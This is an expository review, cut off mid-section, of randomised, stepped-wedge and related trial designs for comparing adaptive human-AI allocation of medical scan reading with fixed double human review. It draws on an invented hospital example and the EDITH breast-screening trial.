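# Randomised, stepped-wedge and natural-experiment designs for comparing adaptive human-AI workflows with fixed human oversight

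## Adaptive and fixed human oversight, and what a trial must compare

Hospitals, lenders, online platforms and other organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their decisions must choose how much human review each decision gets. Under a static baseline, every case gets the same human review, with or without advice from an AI system. Under an adaptive workflow, an allocation rule uses the features of each case or current conditions to determine who makes the decision and how much human review it gets. The rule is usually a score with a threshold, and it sends a case to the AI, to one person or to several. The most direct way to find out which arrangement causes better outcomes is a trial that assigns the arrangement at random.

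The example here is an invented hospital service that reads 100,000 scans a year for signs of cancer. Under its static baseline, two radiologists read every scan, for a total of 200,000 readings. Under its adaptive workflow, an AI system first scores each scan for how suspicious it looks. The 60% of scans with the lowest scores go to reduced review by one radiologist, and the other 40% go to fuller review by two. The service then needs 140,000 readings, 30% fewer.

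The 60,000 scans that the rule sends to one radiologist are the low-review cases, and the remaining 40,000 are the high-review cases. Under the static baseline, scans are labelled by how the rule would have assigned them. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends largely on the low-review cases, because those scans lose their second reader.

### Who decides, who can override and who only checks

"Human oversight" can give a radiologist very different powers. The radiologist may make the decision while the AI only advises. The AI may clear a scan unless a radiologist overrides it within a day. Or the AI may clear the scan and a radiologist may check a sample of its decisions months later, too late to change them. Decision authority means who decides, who can override the decision, and who only checks it afterwards.

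Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use a scale to describe how control is divided between a person and a computer. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a ten-level version that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Inagaki considers the person to have final authority at level 5 and below. An adaptive workflow can put different cases at different levels. In the invented service every scan stays at level 4 or below, but letting the AI clear the lowest-scoring scans alone would move those scans to level 7 or higher.

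Researchers also disagree about who should control the allocation. One principle in the field is that only the human operator should decide when a task passes between human and machine. Inagaki cites a counterargument from William Rouse, an early researcher on the subject, that people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Laboratory studies from the 1990s, which Inagaki reviews, had mixed results. In one, people managed resources better when they switched the automation on themselves. In others, computer-initiated switching worked better when workload could change abruptly, and tired participants often left the automation off when they should have used it.

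In a trial, override rights change what the adaptive arm is. If radiologists in the invented service may request a second reading and do so for a third of the low-review cases, they add 20,000 readings and reduce the saving by a third. The two arms then differ less than a reader of the protocol would expect.

### Forms of allocation rule

Adaptive allocation has origins in both human factors research and machine learning. Human factors researchers asked why a task should always belong to the same performer, and then developed adaptive automation from a University of Illinois project on cockpit automation that began in 1974. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass a case to a person.

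An allocation of work between human and machine is adaptive only if it changes according to a criterion for which division is better. Inagaki describes pilots who must land by hand because a change of wind has moved them to a runway without equipment for automatic landing. Control passes from machine to human, but the change was not based on such a criterion, so he calls the allocation dynamic and not adaptive. Much the same is true when a hospital manager takes the second reader off the list on a busy afternoon.

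The simplest criterion is a fixed threshold on a score. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) use a score *k*(*x*) that estimates, for a case with features *x*, whether the human is more likely than the AI to be right. If *k*(*x*) reaches the threshold, the system uses the human's answer *h*(*x*); otherwise it uses the AI's answer *f*(*x*). An organisation can set the threshold from past data so that a chosen share of cases falls on each side. The invented service does the same with its suspicion score, setting the threshold at the 60th percentile of last year's scans so that 40% would go to fuller review. If the patients grow older or the hospital buys a new scanner, the same threshold may send a different share, such as 45%.

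A rule can also learn from the past errors of both parties. Older methods let a model decline a case at a constant price, so the model's own uncertainty decides. Madras and colleagues replace the constant price with the error the human is likely to make on that particular case. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. A rule based on confidence alone would pass such cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them. The two methods coincide when the human's expected error is the same for every case, which is rarely true of a real radiologist. (Madras and colleagues call the older methods "nonadaptive". In the terms used here both are adaptive workflows, since both vary the review from case to case.)

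Other rules respond to workload. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the threshold depends on the queue of cases waiting for an expert. The system defers a case when the AI's accuracy at that level of confidence is below 1 − *M*/*c*, where *c* is the penalty for a wrong AI answer and *M* is the full penalty for one more deferral, including the delay it causes to later cases. If *c* is 100 units and *M* is 5 when the queue is empty, the threshold is 0.95, and a case on which the AI is right 90% of the time goes to a person. If a long queue raises *M* to 20, the threshold drops to 0.80 and the AI handles the same case.

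Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, base the rule on fatigue instead. In one of their example curves, a person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% after a warm-up, then falls towards 70% as cases accumulate, so a hard case late in a session may be safer with the AI. Neither method has evidence from a live service. Saketos and colleagues used synthetic data and mathematics and medical exam questions, and assumed that experts are always right. Zhang and colleagues simulated the fatigue.

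Chu and Rouse tested workload rules with people in an early NASA-funded study from the late 1970s, *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*. Eight engineering students worked in a simulated cockpit where a computer could take over some of the waiting tasks. Under the fixed policy, the computer switched on at a threshold of three waiting events. Under the adaptive policy, the threshold dropped to one whenever the student had to fly by hand. In the runs with frequent events and possible autopilot failures, tasks waited 19.0 seconds on average without the computer, 15.5 with the fixed policy and 13.3 with the adaptive one. The students' ratings of their own effort did not differ significantly between the two policies.

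The result favours adaptation, but the comparison was weak. Both policies brought in the computer according to workload, so both were adaptive workflows by the definitions above. The study compared two allocation rules and did not test either against a static baseline.

### Why test-set accuracy cannot settle the question

Developers usually test an allocation rule on old scans with known diagnoses, each paired with the AI's output and a stored human reading. The rule picks one of the two answers for each scan, and the developers count how often the pick is right. Palomba and colleagues object that this measures the accuracy of the human-AI team without isolating what deferral contributed. They propose comparing the human's and the AI's correctness on the same cases, or on similar ones close to the threshold. This is a much better calculation, but it still treats the human answer *h*(*x*)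 as a fixed property of the scan, when a radiologist's answer also depends on the workflow in which she gives it.

A radiologist may read a scan differently if they know a colleague will also read it. Behaviour also changes as people gain experience with the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, model three such changes: increasingly over-relying on the algorithm, growing indifferent to its alerts, and gradually learning when to trust it. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, reliance could shift again outside the experiment, for instance if the tool's false-positive rate rose. Yet only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed accounted for changes in behaviour over time.

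The rule also changes which cases people see. Suppose 600 of the 100,000 scans show a cancer and the score places 540 of them among the high-review cases. Under the static baseline, a radiologist sees 6 cancers in every 1,000 scans. Under the adaptive workflow, the fuller-review list has 13.5 per 1,000 and the reduced-review list has 1. Someone who reads the reduced-review list for a week may not see any cancers. The stored readings come from the old mixture, so they cannot show whether radiologists stay attentive when almost every scan is normal, or whether they call back too many people from a list they know is suspicious.

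Outcomes also depend on what happens after the decision, because a patient benefits from a correct reading only if she comes back for further tests and gets treatment in time. Wang and Baiocchi stress that the clinician receives the algorithm's help while the patient has the outcome, so a useful algorithm can show no benefit if it delivers its advice badly. Their framework assumes that the help reaches the patient only through the clinician's decision about her, but an adaptive workflow can break that assumption. If the invented service uses the time saved by doing 60,000 fewer readings to shorten the wait for biopsies, patients benefit even where every reading stays the same. The wait may instead grow if the new workflow recalls more people.

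Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, reaches a similar position from research on pilots. A good forecast of an operator's mistake does not establish that intervening will help, because intervening changes the situation the forecast described. Vogl therefore wants studies that compare adaptation with static automation, deliberate restraint and other plausible policies, and measure the joint performance of person and machine.

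### The terms a trial needs

In a randomised trial, each scan, radiologist or hospital is assigned to an arrangement by chance. If enough are assigned, the groups differ on average only in the arrangement, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is an effect of the arrangement.

Each scan has two potential outcomes, the result *Y*(A) under the adaptive workflow and the result *Y*(S) under the static baseline, but only one occurs. If a single radiologist misses a cancer, nobody sees what the second would have found, and recovering such missing human decisions requires separate methods. A trial cannot measure *Y*(A) − *Y*(S) for one patient, but randomisation lets it estimate the average over many.

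The estimand is the exact quantity that the trial is designed to estimate. For the invented service, it could be the difference in cancers found per 1,000 scans if all 100,000 went through the adaptive workflow rather than the static baseline, which would help a hospital decide whether to adopt the workflow. It could also be the effect of a second reading on scans whose score is right at the threshold, which would help the hospital decide where to set the threshold. A good estimate of one of these quantities can be a poor estimate of the other.

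Interference occurs when one case's assignment affects the decision or outcome in another case. Palomba and colleagues assume no interference. Wang and Baiocchi allow a clinician's earlier cases to affect her later ones, but not her colleagues' cases. A rule that responds to workload violates both assumptions by design, because each scan sent to the shared queue changes the threshold for the next scan, whoever reads it. Randomising individual scans also requires people to switch between two ways of working. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that most trials of prediction tools do this, although decision-makers tend to apply a consistent policy across cases.

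Researchers often respond by randomising clusters, which are groups that get the same arrangement together, such as a hospital, a clinic day or all the cases of one radiologist. In a stepped-wedge trial, all clusters start under the static baseline and switch in random order. In other cluster trials, each cluster keeps one arrangement throughout. Randomising clusters reduces precision because scans from one hospital resemble each other in patients, equipment and staff. As a result, 10,000 scans from a single site give a less precise estimate of the arrangement's effect than 10,000 spread over many sites.

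The adaptive workflow promises fewer readings but not necessarily more cancers found, so its supporters need to show that it is non-inferior, meaning that it loses little detection. Before the trial, the investigators fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. Suppose the static baseline finds 5 cancers per 1,000 scans and the margin is 0.5. The adaptive workflow passes if even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, is a loss smaller than 0.5 per 1,000. In this service that margin would allow almost 50 extra missed cancers a year, so choosing it is primarily a clinical and ethical judgement rather than a statistical one. A finding of "no significant difference" without a margin is much weaker evidence, because a small trial can easily miss a loss of that size.

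An adaptive trial differs from a trial of an adaptive workflow, which can have a completely fixed design. In an adaptive trial, the study design may change at planned interim analyses, even if the arrangements being compared are static. For example, the investigators might drop one of two thresholds halfway through or stop early. The distinction is harder to maintain when the workflow uses a rule that keeps learning. The rule Saketos and colleagues propose updates its estimates of the AI's accuracy after every completed expert review, so the treatment changes during the trial even if the design does not. Wang and Baiocchi avoid this problem by assuming that the algorithm stays the same throughout. Investigators who test a learning rule must state whether their estimand concerns one frozen version of it or the whole procedure, including updates.

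## Defining the two arms so that the trial tests adaptive allocation

A trial that compares an adaptive AI workflow with usual practice tests four changes at once. In the invented hospital service, radiologists would get advice from an AI system, see that advice before forming their own opinion, and do fewer readings, and a rule would choose which scans get a second reader. Only the last change is adaptive allocation. If the adaptive arm finds more cancers, the trial would show that the four changes together work better than usual practice, but the gain could come entirely from the AI advice.

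### What each comparator isolates

Suppose again that 600 of the 100,000 scans show a cancer and that 540 of these are among the high-review cases. Without AI advice, two radiologists together find five in six of the cancers and one radiologist finds three in four. AI advice raises each detection rate by five percentage points.

| Arrangement | Readings a year | Cancers found a year |
|---|---|---|
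| Two radiologists, no AI advice | 200,000 | 500 |
| Two radiologists with AI advice | 200,000 | 530 |
| One radiologist with AI advice | 100,000 | 480 |
| One or two radiologists, chosen at random (60% get one), with AI advice | 140,000 | 500 |
| One or two radiologists, chosen by the allocation rule, with AI advice | 140,000 | 525 |

A trial of the adaptive workflow against usual practice would show 25 more cancers detected a year. AI advice adds 30, removing 60,000 readings at random loses 30, and directing the remaining second readings to suspicious scans recovers 25. A hospital that already gives AI advice to both radiologists detects 530 cancers a year, so with the adaptive workflow it would detect 5 fewer in return for 60,000 fewer readings.

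**People alone** are the right comparator for a manager deciding whether to replace the present service with the new one. The difference between the arms is the effect of the whole bundle, which no later analysis can reliably divide into parts. The sum above works only because the example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that AI advice helps one radiologist exactly as much as it helps two and that radiologists read the same way in every arrangement.

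**People with AI at a fixed level of review** see the same advice at the same point in their work, and every scan gets two readers. Comparing this arm with people alone isolates the effect of the AI advice, and comparing it with the adaptive workflow measures the effect of the rule removing a reader from low-review cases. The second comparison combines the effect of less human work with the effect of which cases the rule chooses. Hospitals often want to know this combined effect, but it cannot show whether the rule chooses cases better than chance.

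*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, including ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI system read the same 55,581 mammograms. This design separates the effect of adding AI from the effect of removing a radiologist. The two radiologists alone found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 examinations, both radiologists with the AI found 4.84, and one radiologist with the AI found 4.70. Adding the AI therefore gained 0.34 per 1,000, and removing a radiologist then lost 0.14. A trial comparing one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists would have measured only the net gain of 0.20. However, because two radiologists read every mammogram, the study could not show how a radiologist reads without a colleague.

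**Random allocation at the same automation rate** gives reduced review to the same share of scans as the rule does, but picks them by lottery. Both arms have the same AI advice and the same 140,000 readings, so the difference between them, 25 cancers in the example, measures how well the rule chooses cases. This is the cleanest test of adaptive allocation, but it is hard to run because the lottery would leave about 324 of the 540 cancers among the suspicious scans with a single reader. An ethics committee would probably object where two readers are standard, though less strongly where one is, because the lottery then only adds second readings. Investigators could confine the lottery to scans with scores near the threshold, but the result would then apply only to those scans.

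Testing the effect of reading order requires a separate pair of arms. Both would have AI advice and the same number of radiologists, but in one arm the radiologist would record an opinion before seeing the AI's. Otherwise, an adaptive workflow in which the AI scores scans first can look better or worse than a second-reader workflow only because its radiologists saw the AI's opinion early.

### Yoked controls and what they have found

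A **yoked control** receives a copy of another participant's allocation schedule. If the system takes over a task for one person from the fourth to the sixth minute, it takes over the same task for the yoked partner during the same minutes, whatever the partner is doing. Both people get the same amount of automation and the same number of switches, but only the first person's schedule responds to their own state.

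This matters most for rules based on workload or fatigue, because switching between tasks can itself help or disturb people. For a rule based on scan features, copying the sequence of one-reader and two-reader decisions from one clinic day to another has much the same effect as assigning them by lottery, except that it also preserves runs, such as ten single-reader scans in a row.

The NASA study *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) used both kinds of control. Earlier experiments had found that people tracked a moving target better when a computer took over and handed back the task according to their electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity in the brain. But the extra switching alone might have produced the benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to three groups. In the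 adaptive group, each person's own EEG controlled the switches. Each person in the yoked group received the exact sequence of switches from an adaptive participant, and each person in the third group received a random sequence that resembled an adaptive participant's.

The adaptive group had significantly lower tracking error than either control group and rated its workload lower. The yoked group had the same number of switches in the same order, so the adaptive group's advantage came from matching the schedule to the person using it.

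A schedule can also harm performance by responding to the person. In *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task*, participants spent 40 minutes looking for a green letter K among two, five or nine distractors. One rule removed distractors when a person's EEG indicated rising engagement and added them when engagement fell. A second rule did the reverse. Each participant had a yoked partner who saw the same changes. Performance declined over the session only among people whose own engagement drove the reversed rule. The first, more sensible rule had no advantage over its yoked copy on this measure, because neither group declined.

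In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues did not find the performance benefit that Prinzel and colleagues had found. Forty students did a tracking task, managed resources and watched an automated system for failures. Half had an EEG-controlled schedule, which the computer updated every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of recording, and the other half were yoked to them. No performance measure differed significantly between the groups, but students prone to complacency about automation had better awareness of the situation under the adaptive schedule. Each group had only 20 students, divided further by system reliability and complacency, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

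In a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, participants pressed a button to get ten seconds of automation, and yoked partners received the same ten-second periods without asking. People who controlled the button managed resources worse and reported more workload, seemingly because they had to decide when to ask for help. If radiologists in an adaptive workflow can request second readings, a comparison arm that receives the same number without having to ask would reveal any such effect.

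None of these experiments compared the adaptive schedule with a constant level of automation. A yoked partner may get help at bad moments and do worse than someone whose level of automation never changes. If an adaptive schedule beats its yoked copy, then matching help to the operator's state matters, but the schedule may still do worse than a constant level. Answering both questions requires three arms: the adaptive workflow, a yoked or random copy of it, and a fixed level of review. The evidence also comes from short laboratory sessions and concerns the moment-to-moment state of one operator, so it offers little evidence on whether a suspicion score sends the right scans to a second radiologist.

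### EDITH, a trial with a triage arm

Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH) is a British trial of AI in breast screening that includes an adaptive workflow. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The investigators randomise clinic days in equal numbers to three arms, or about 220,000 women per arm.

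| | Control arm | Second-reader arm | Triage arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers before arbitration | Two | One | One if the AI rates cancer unlikely, two if likely |
| When the AI is used | Not used | After the human reader | Before the human readers, who know its result |
| Arbitration | Standard human arbitration | Standard human arbitration | After any disagreement, and always for a very high AI score |

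In arbitration, a third expert or a panel makes the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests. This makes the control arm slightly less static than it sounds, because scans on which the two readers disagree get extra human review. Every scan in the control arm gets the same number of first readings, and the protocol for disagreements is part of the baseline. The triage arm can also give a scan more human review than the control arm does, because the highest-scoring scans go to arbitration even if both readers consider them normal.

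In every arm, at least one person looks at every image, and at least two people make the final decisions about cancer detection. The two-person requirement seems to apply to decisions to recall. Under the triage rule, if the AI rates a scan as unlikely to show cancer and its single reader considers it normal, the scan appears not to need a second person.

#### The control is a service that also uses AI on other days

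The three arms run side by side at each centre, so readers in the control arm may have used AI the day before. According to the EDITH study's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each centre also begins with a short set-up period so that staff can check the system and get used to its output. During this period, two experts read the images in the standard way, but the AI may also analyse them, and the experts may take its result into account.

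The set-up period is close to the missing comparator, in which two people would read with AI advice at a fixed level of review. It cannot serve as that comparator because the centres do not randomise women to it and it always comes first, when staff have the least experience. The set-up period also means that EDITH's control is double reading by people who already know the AI system. If working with AI changes how they read on other days, the trial will compare AI with a control that differs from a service that has never used it.

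#### Which AI system a centre uses

The investigators randomly allocate one approved AI tool to each centre, which uses it in both AI arms. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported five tools when the government announced the trial. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reported four when recruitment started at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of the 30 sites.

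Each centre therefore supplies control days for its own tool, so differences between centres do not distort the comparison of AI with no AI. Comparing one tool with another is much harder, because four tools over 30 centres leave only seven or eight centres for each. The investigators plan to run the tools on the same stored mammograms near the end of the trial, which will compare the tools' accuracy but not their effect on readers. The trial's main result will be an average over several tools, so it could hide the difference between a good tool and a poor one.

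#### Detection, recall and scans that the AI cannot read

EDITH has two primary outcomes, cancer detection and recall. The trial aims to show superiority on detection, and its investigators regard 1 extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, in line with the difference seen in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI triage. An AI arm is non-inferior on recall if it leads to no more than 2 additional recalls per 1,000 women, a margin the investigators set with patient and public representatives. In an arm of 220,000 women, these figures correspond to 220 extra cancers detected and 440 additional recalls.

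In the ISRCTN entry, the null hypothesis for detection covers every difference smaller than 1 per 1,000 in either direction. This is unusual, because a superiority trial normally tests whether the difference is zero and uses the clinically meaningful difference to set the sample size. If the wording is taken literally, a true gain of 0.8 per 1,000, or 176 extra cancers in one arm, would count as a failure. Even an effect as large as MASAI's would almost never pass, because the whole confidence interval would have to lie above 1 per 1,000. The 1 per 1,000 figure was probably meant for setting the sample size, but the statistical analysis plan needs to make this clear.

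Superiority in cancer detection is also a demanding goal for triage. A triage arm that found as many cancers as the control arm with far fewer readings would not meet it, although many screening services would welcome that result. The case for adopting triage would then depend on the secondary outcomes and the economic evaluation, which cover workload and cost.

The investigators will analyse every woman in the arm to which her clinic day was randomised. Mammograms that the AI cannot read, for example because of breast implants, go to two human readers in all three arms but still count towards the assigned arm. Including them means the result describes the workflow as a hospital would run it, but it also dilutes the contrast between the arms. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the report of the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, found that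 the AI's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the examinations that reached it. At that rate, a workflow that detected 1 extra cancer per 1,000 readable scans and none among the rest would detect about 0.9 extra per 1,000 overall.

Technical faults can dilute the contrast more. In GEMINI, an old coding error meant that the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never went to the AI. A trial therefore needs to record how many cases received the allocation that the rule specified, so that readers can tell a technical fault from an ineffective workflow.

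#### Opt-out consent

Women learn about EDITH through a link in their screening invitation and take part unless they object. They can opt out by phone or email, when they make the appointment, or at the appointment. If a woman opts out by then, two people read her images without AI and the trial does not use her data. If she opts out later, the AI may already have contributed to her screening result, which the hospital cannot undo, but the investigators exclude her data from the trial results.

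A separate group of women has registered with the National Data Opt-out, which stops the use of their health records for research and planning. The trial still randomises these women and may use AI on their images unless they also object to the AI, but it does not collect their data for the results. According to the EDITH study's information sheet, women will not know which arm they are in, so knowledge of the arm should not affect who opts out.

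The results will apply to women who accept that AI may be used, which could be almost everyone. In GEMINI, 93 of 17,421 women (about 0.5%) opted out. A similar opt-out rate in EDITH would hardly affect the average, but it could still matter if objections were concentrated in one community.

### What a direct comparison of EDITH's AI arms would show

The investigators will compare the second-reader arm and the triage arm each with the control arm. The registered primary analysis does not compare the two AI arms with each other, which invites the common mistake of concluding that one is better because only that one beat the control. Suppose that triage detects 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 than the control, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.5, and that AI as second reader detects 0.5 more, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.1. Only triage would be shown to be superior to the control. But the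 difference between the two AI arms is 0.4, with an interval from about −0.2 to 1.0, so the trial would not have shown that triage is better than AI as second reader.

Adding a direct comparison would be easy, because clinic days at the same centre, with the same AI tool, have been randomised to both arms. It would estimate which AI procedure finds more cancers, recalls fewer women and uses fewer readings, which would help a screening service that has already decided to use AI.

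Comparing the triage arm with the second-reader arm would not isolate adaptive allocation. The second-reader arm resembles a static baseline with one human reader and AI, so the triage arm adds second human readings for scans that look suspicious. But the triage arm also shows the AI's result before the person reads the scan, and it sends scans with very high scores to arbitration whatever the readers conclude. Any of these differences could change detection. Even if both arms had the same reading order and arbitration rule, the triage arm would use more human readings, and an equal number of second readings assigned by lottery might also improve detection.

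Earlier studies suggest that the two AI procedures may differ more in recalls than in detection. Sossavi and colleagues report two studies that simulated both kinds of workflow on the same stored screens. In a Swedish set of 14,772 screens, triage found 8.19 cancers per 1,000 and AI as second reader found 8.12, with recall rates of 2.81% and 3.80%, a difference of almost 10 women per 1,000. In a Turkish set of 18,421 screens, triage found 5.43 cancers per 1,000 and AI as second reader found 5.48, with recall rates of 4.48% and 5.91%.

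These figures are a weak guide to EDITH. The Swedish simulation let the AI clear low-scoring scans without a human reader. The Turkish one also let the AI recall the highest-scoring women without a human reader, and its researchers chose a threshold using the same data they tested it on. EDITH requires a person for both kinds of decision. Still, if the difference in detection is about this small, even 220,000 women in each arm would be too few to measure it well.

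A fourth arm would come much closer to testing allocation. Readers would see the AI's result first, as in the triage arm, and the highest scores would still go to arbitration, but two people would read every scan. Comparing this arm with the triage arm would show the effect of removing the second reader from scans with low scores. With the same total of 660,000 women, each arm would have 165,000, so every comparison would lose some precision. To find out whether the score identifies the right scans for a second reader, the investigators would still need an arm with random allocation.

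### When the algorithm or its threshold changes during the trial

EDITH's registry entry lists a planned recruitment period of May 2026 to November 2028, and an AI developer could release several new versions in that time. Investigators therefore have to choose between testing one frozen version and testing the whole update procedure, even when the rule does not learn by itself. This choice determines what the estimate applies to after the trial.

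The software's version number is not enough to identify the treatment, because changing how the software is used or its threshold also changes the treatment. Five of the studies reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues used the same version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0. Some displayed its marks to radiologists, some used it as a second reader, and others used it for triage with different cut-offs. In a Danish simulation with 257,671 screens that used this version as a second reader, raising the threshold from about 9.57 to about 9.71 on its ten-point scale reduced cancers found from 5.53 to 5.13 per 1,000 and recalls from 3.36% to 2.71% of women. The difference in recalls, 6.5 per 1,000, is more than three times EDITH's margin.

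Thresholds may also differ between hospitals on purpose. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each of two screening centres to set a threshold suited to the local recall rate. It had said it would do this before clinical use at any centre in the national programme. In a trial of that system, the treatment would be the algorithm plus the local calibration procedure. A hospital that later installed the algorithm with another centre's threshold would not be using what the trial had tested.

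#### Freezing the workflow

The simplest solution is to keep the model, threshold, display and allocation rule unchanged until the last participant has been assigned. The estimand is then clear, and all the data contribute to estimating it. However, the result may concern a product that is no longer sold.

The workflow can change even when the threshold is frozen. If the share of scans sent to two readers drifts from 40% to 45%, the investigators could keep the threshold and accept the extra work, or adjust it to restore the 40%. Both are reasonable, but they are different treatments, so the protocol has to state which one applies. It also needs a safety exception that lets staff immediately correct a software fault that starts to hide cancers, and the analysts need to know the date of the correction.

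#### Version-locked blocks

Investigators can allow updates only on planned dates, such as every six months, and hold everything fixed between them. Within each block between updates, they continue to randomise clinic days to the adaptive workflow or the static baseline. Each version of the workflow then has its own control group from the same period, so analysts can estimate its effect separately before combining the blocks.

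This compares each version fairly with the baseline but compares the versions less well with each other. Suppose version 1 finds 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 than the baseline in the first block, and version 2 finds 0.6 more in the second. The new version may be better, or the radiologists may have learned to use the system. Comparison with the control group removes the effects of changes that affect both arms alike, such as an older population, but not the effects of experience that people gain only in the adaptive arm. Each block also has fewer cases than the whole trial, so its estimate is less precise.

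#### Randomising versions within sites

Running the old and new versions in the same hospital and randomising clinic days between them gives a stronger comparison, because patients, season and staff experience are then similar on average. EDITH randomly allocates tools to centres, but each centre has only one tool, so tools cannot be compared within a centre.

The hospital must keep two versions working, and radiologists must know how to work with both. The main difficulty is that the two versions may route few scans differently. If they route 95% of scans identically, any difference in routing can only affect the remaining 5%. Investigators can improve precision by scoring every scan with both versions, storing the outputs without showing or using them, and then randomising only the scans on which the versions disagree. This isolates the effect of a different routing decision for those scans,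 but it misses any effect that the new version has through the rest of the list, for instance if its marks distract readers.

#### Platform trials

A platform trial has one lasting protocol and a shared control arm, and investigators can add or drop treatments while it runs. They can add a new AI version as a new arm without starting a separate trial, which suits a field in which products change faster than trials finish. Sharing the control arm also reduces the number of participants needed.

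Controls recruited before a new arm opened can bias the comparison. Suppose the static baseline finds 5.0 cancers per 1,000 in the first year, 5.3 in the second and 5.6 in the third, because the hospitals are replacing their scanners. A new version joins in the third year and has no effect, so it also finds 5.6. If the analysts compare it with the controls from all three years, which average 5.3, they will see a false gain of 0.3 per 1,000. They can avoid this error by using only the controls from the third year.

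Using only concurrent controls, those who could have been assigned to the new arm at the time, avoids this bias but makes the control group smaller. A statistical model can instead include the earlier controls and adjust for the calendar period, which works if time has the same effect in every arm. That is doubtful in a trial of human oversight, because staff in the AI arms may be gaining experience that changes their results while the control arm stays much the same. Concurrent controls are therefore the safer choice for the main analysis.

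#### Testing the update procedure itself

When a rule learns continuously, like the queue-based rule of Saketos and colleagues, investigators can treat its update procedure as part of the intervention, because freezing the rule would remove the feature its designers want to test. The protocol then fixes what data the rule may learn from, what may change, what checks an update must pass, and who can stop it. The estimand is the effect of running that procedure for the length of the trial.

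To imitate real use, the adaptive rule should learn only from its own arm and from whatever checks the hospital intends to keep. In the control arm, two radiologists read every scan, which produces better information about low-review cases than the adaptive arm does. If the rule learns from both arms, the adaptive workflow benefits from double reading that would end once the hospital adopted the workflow everywhere. A single rule that learns across hospitals also creates interference, because decisions at one hospital affect later cases at another. If the rule changes only twice during the trial, the trial has tested only two updates, which is weak evidence that the procedure will make good ones in future.

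### Reporting rules and regulatory permission

Two reporting guidelines published in 2020, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for reports of completed trials, require investigators to state which version of the algorithm they use. According to CONSORT-AI's explanation, they should also report whether the version changed during the trial, what changed and why. Both guidelines also require investigators to describe the system's output, how it contributes to decisions, and how they handle missing or poor-quality input data. In a trial of adaptive allocation, a full answer to these items would include the threshold and the routing rule.

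Neither guideline forbids changes or explains how to analyse them. CONSORT-AI also does not cover systems that learn continuously, because its developers knew of no real examples in health care at the time. A trial of an adaptive allocation rule could satisfy the version item by naming the version at the start and still leave readers unable to tell what was in use when a particular patient was scanned. A dated log of every model, threshold and rule, linked to each case, would solve this.

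In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some medical software to change after authorisation without a new application each time. Under its final guidance on predetermined change control plans, issued in December 2024, the manufacturer submits a plan containing a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer may make the listed changes as the plan describes. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and anything outside the plan may need a new submission. For example, a plan could cover retraining on images from new scanners and set a minimum accuracy for each update.

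Such permission allows a manufacturer to sell the updated device, and it can rest largely on tests of accuracy on stored cases. An update can pass these tests and still change how many scans go to one reader, how often radiologists override the AI, and how many women they recall. Investigators who test a device with an authorised plan can use that plan as the written update procedure, or ask the manufacturer to hold back updates until the next version-locked block. If they do neither, the manufacturer may lawfully change the treatment during the trial.

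## Finding out what the other decision-maker would have done

Suppose the invented hospital service goes further and lets the AI clear its lowest-scoring scans without anyone reading them. Each woman whose scan the AI clears gets a letter saying her result is normal. Nobody knows whether a radiologist would have recalled her, and because she has no further tests, nobody knows whether she has cancer. So the hospital's ordinary records cannot show whether the AI cleared the right scans.

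### The missing decision and the missing truth

If a radiologist's decision on a scan is missing, a radiologist can supply it later by reading the stored image. That reading cannot establish whether the woman had cancer, because two people can overlook the same tumour. A cancer registry might reveal the tumour two years later, but the entry would not show whether a radiologist could have seen it at screening.

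In the **selective labels** problem, the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, so outcomes are not missing at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in bail hearings. If a judge requires an arrestee to deposit cash as a condition of release, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released without a deposit.

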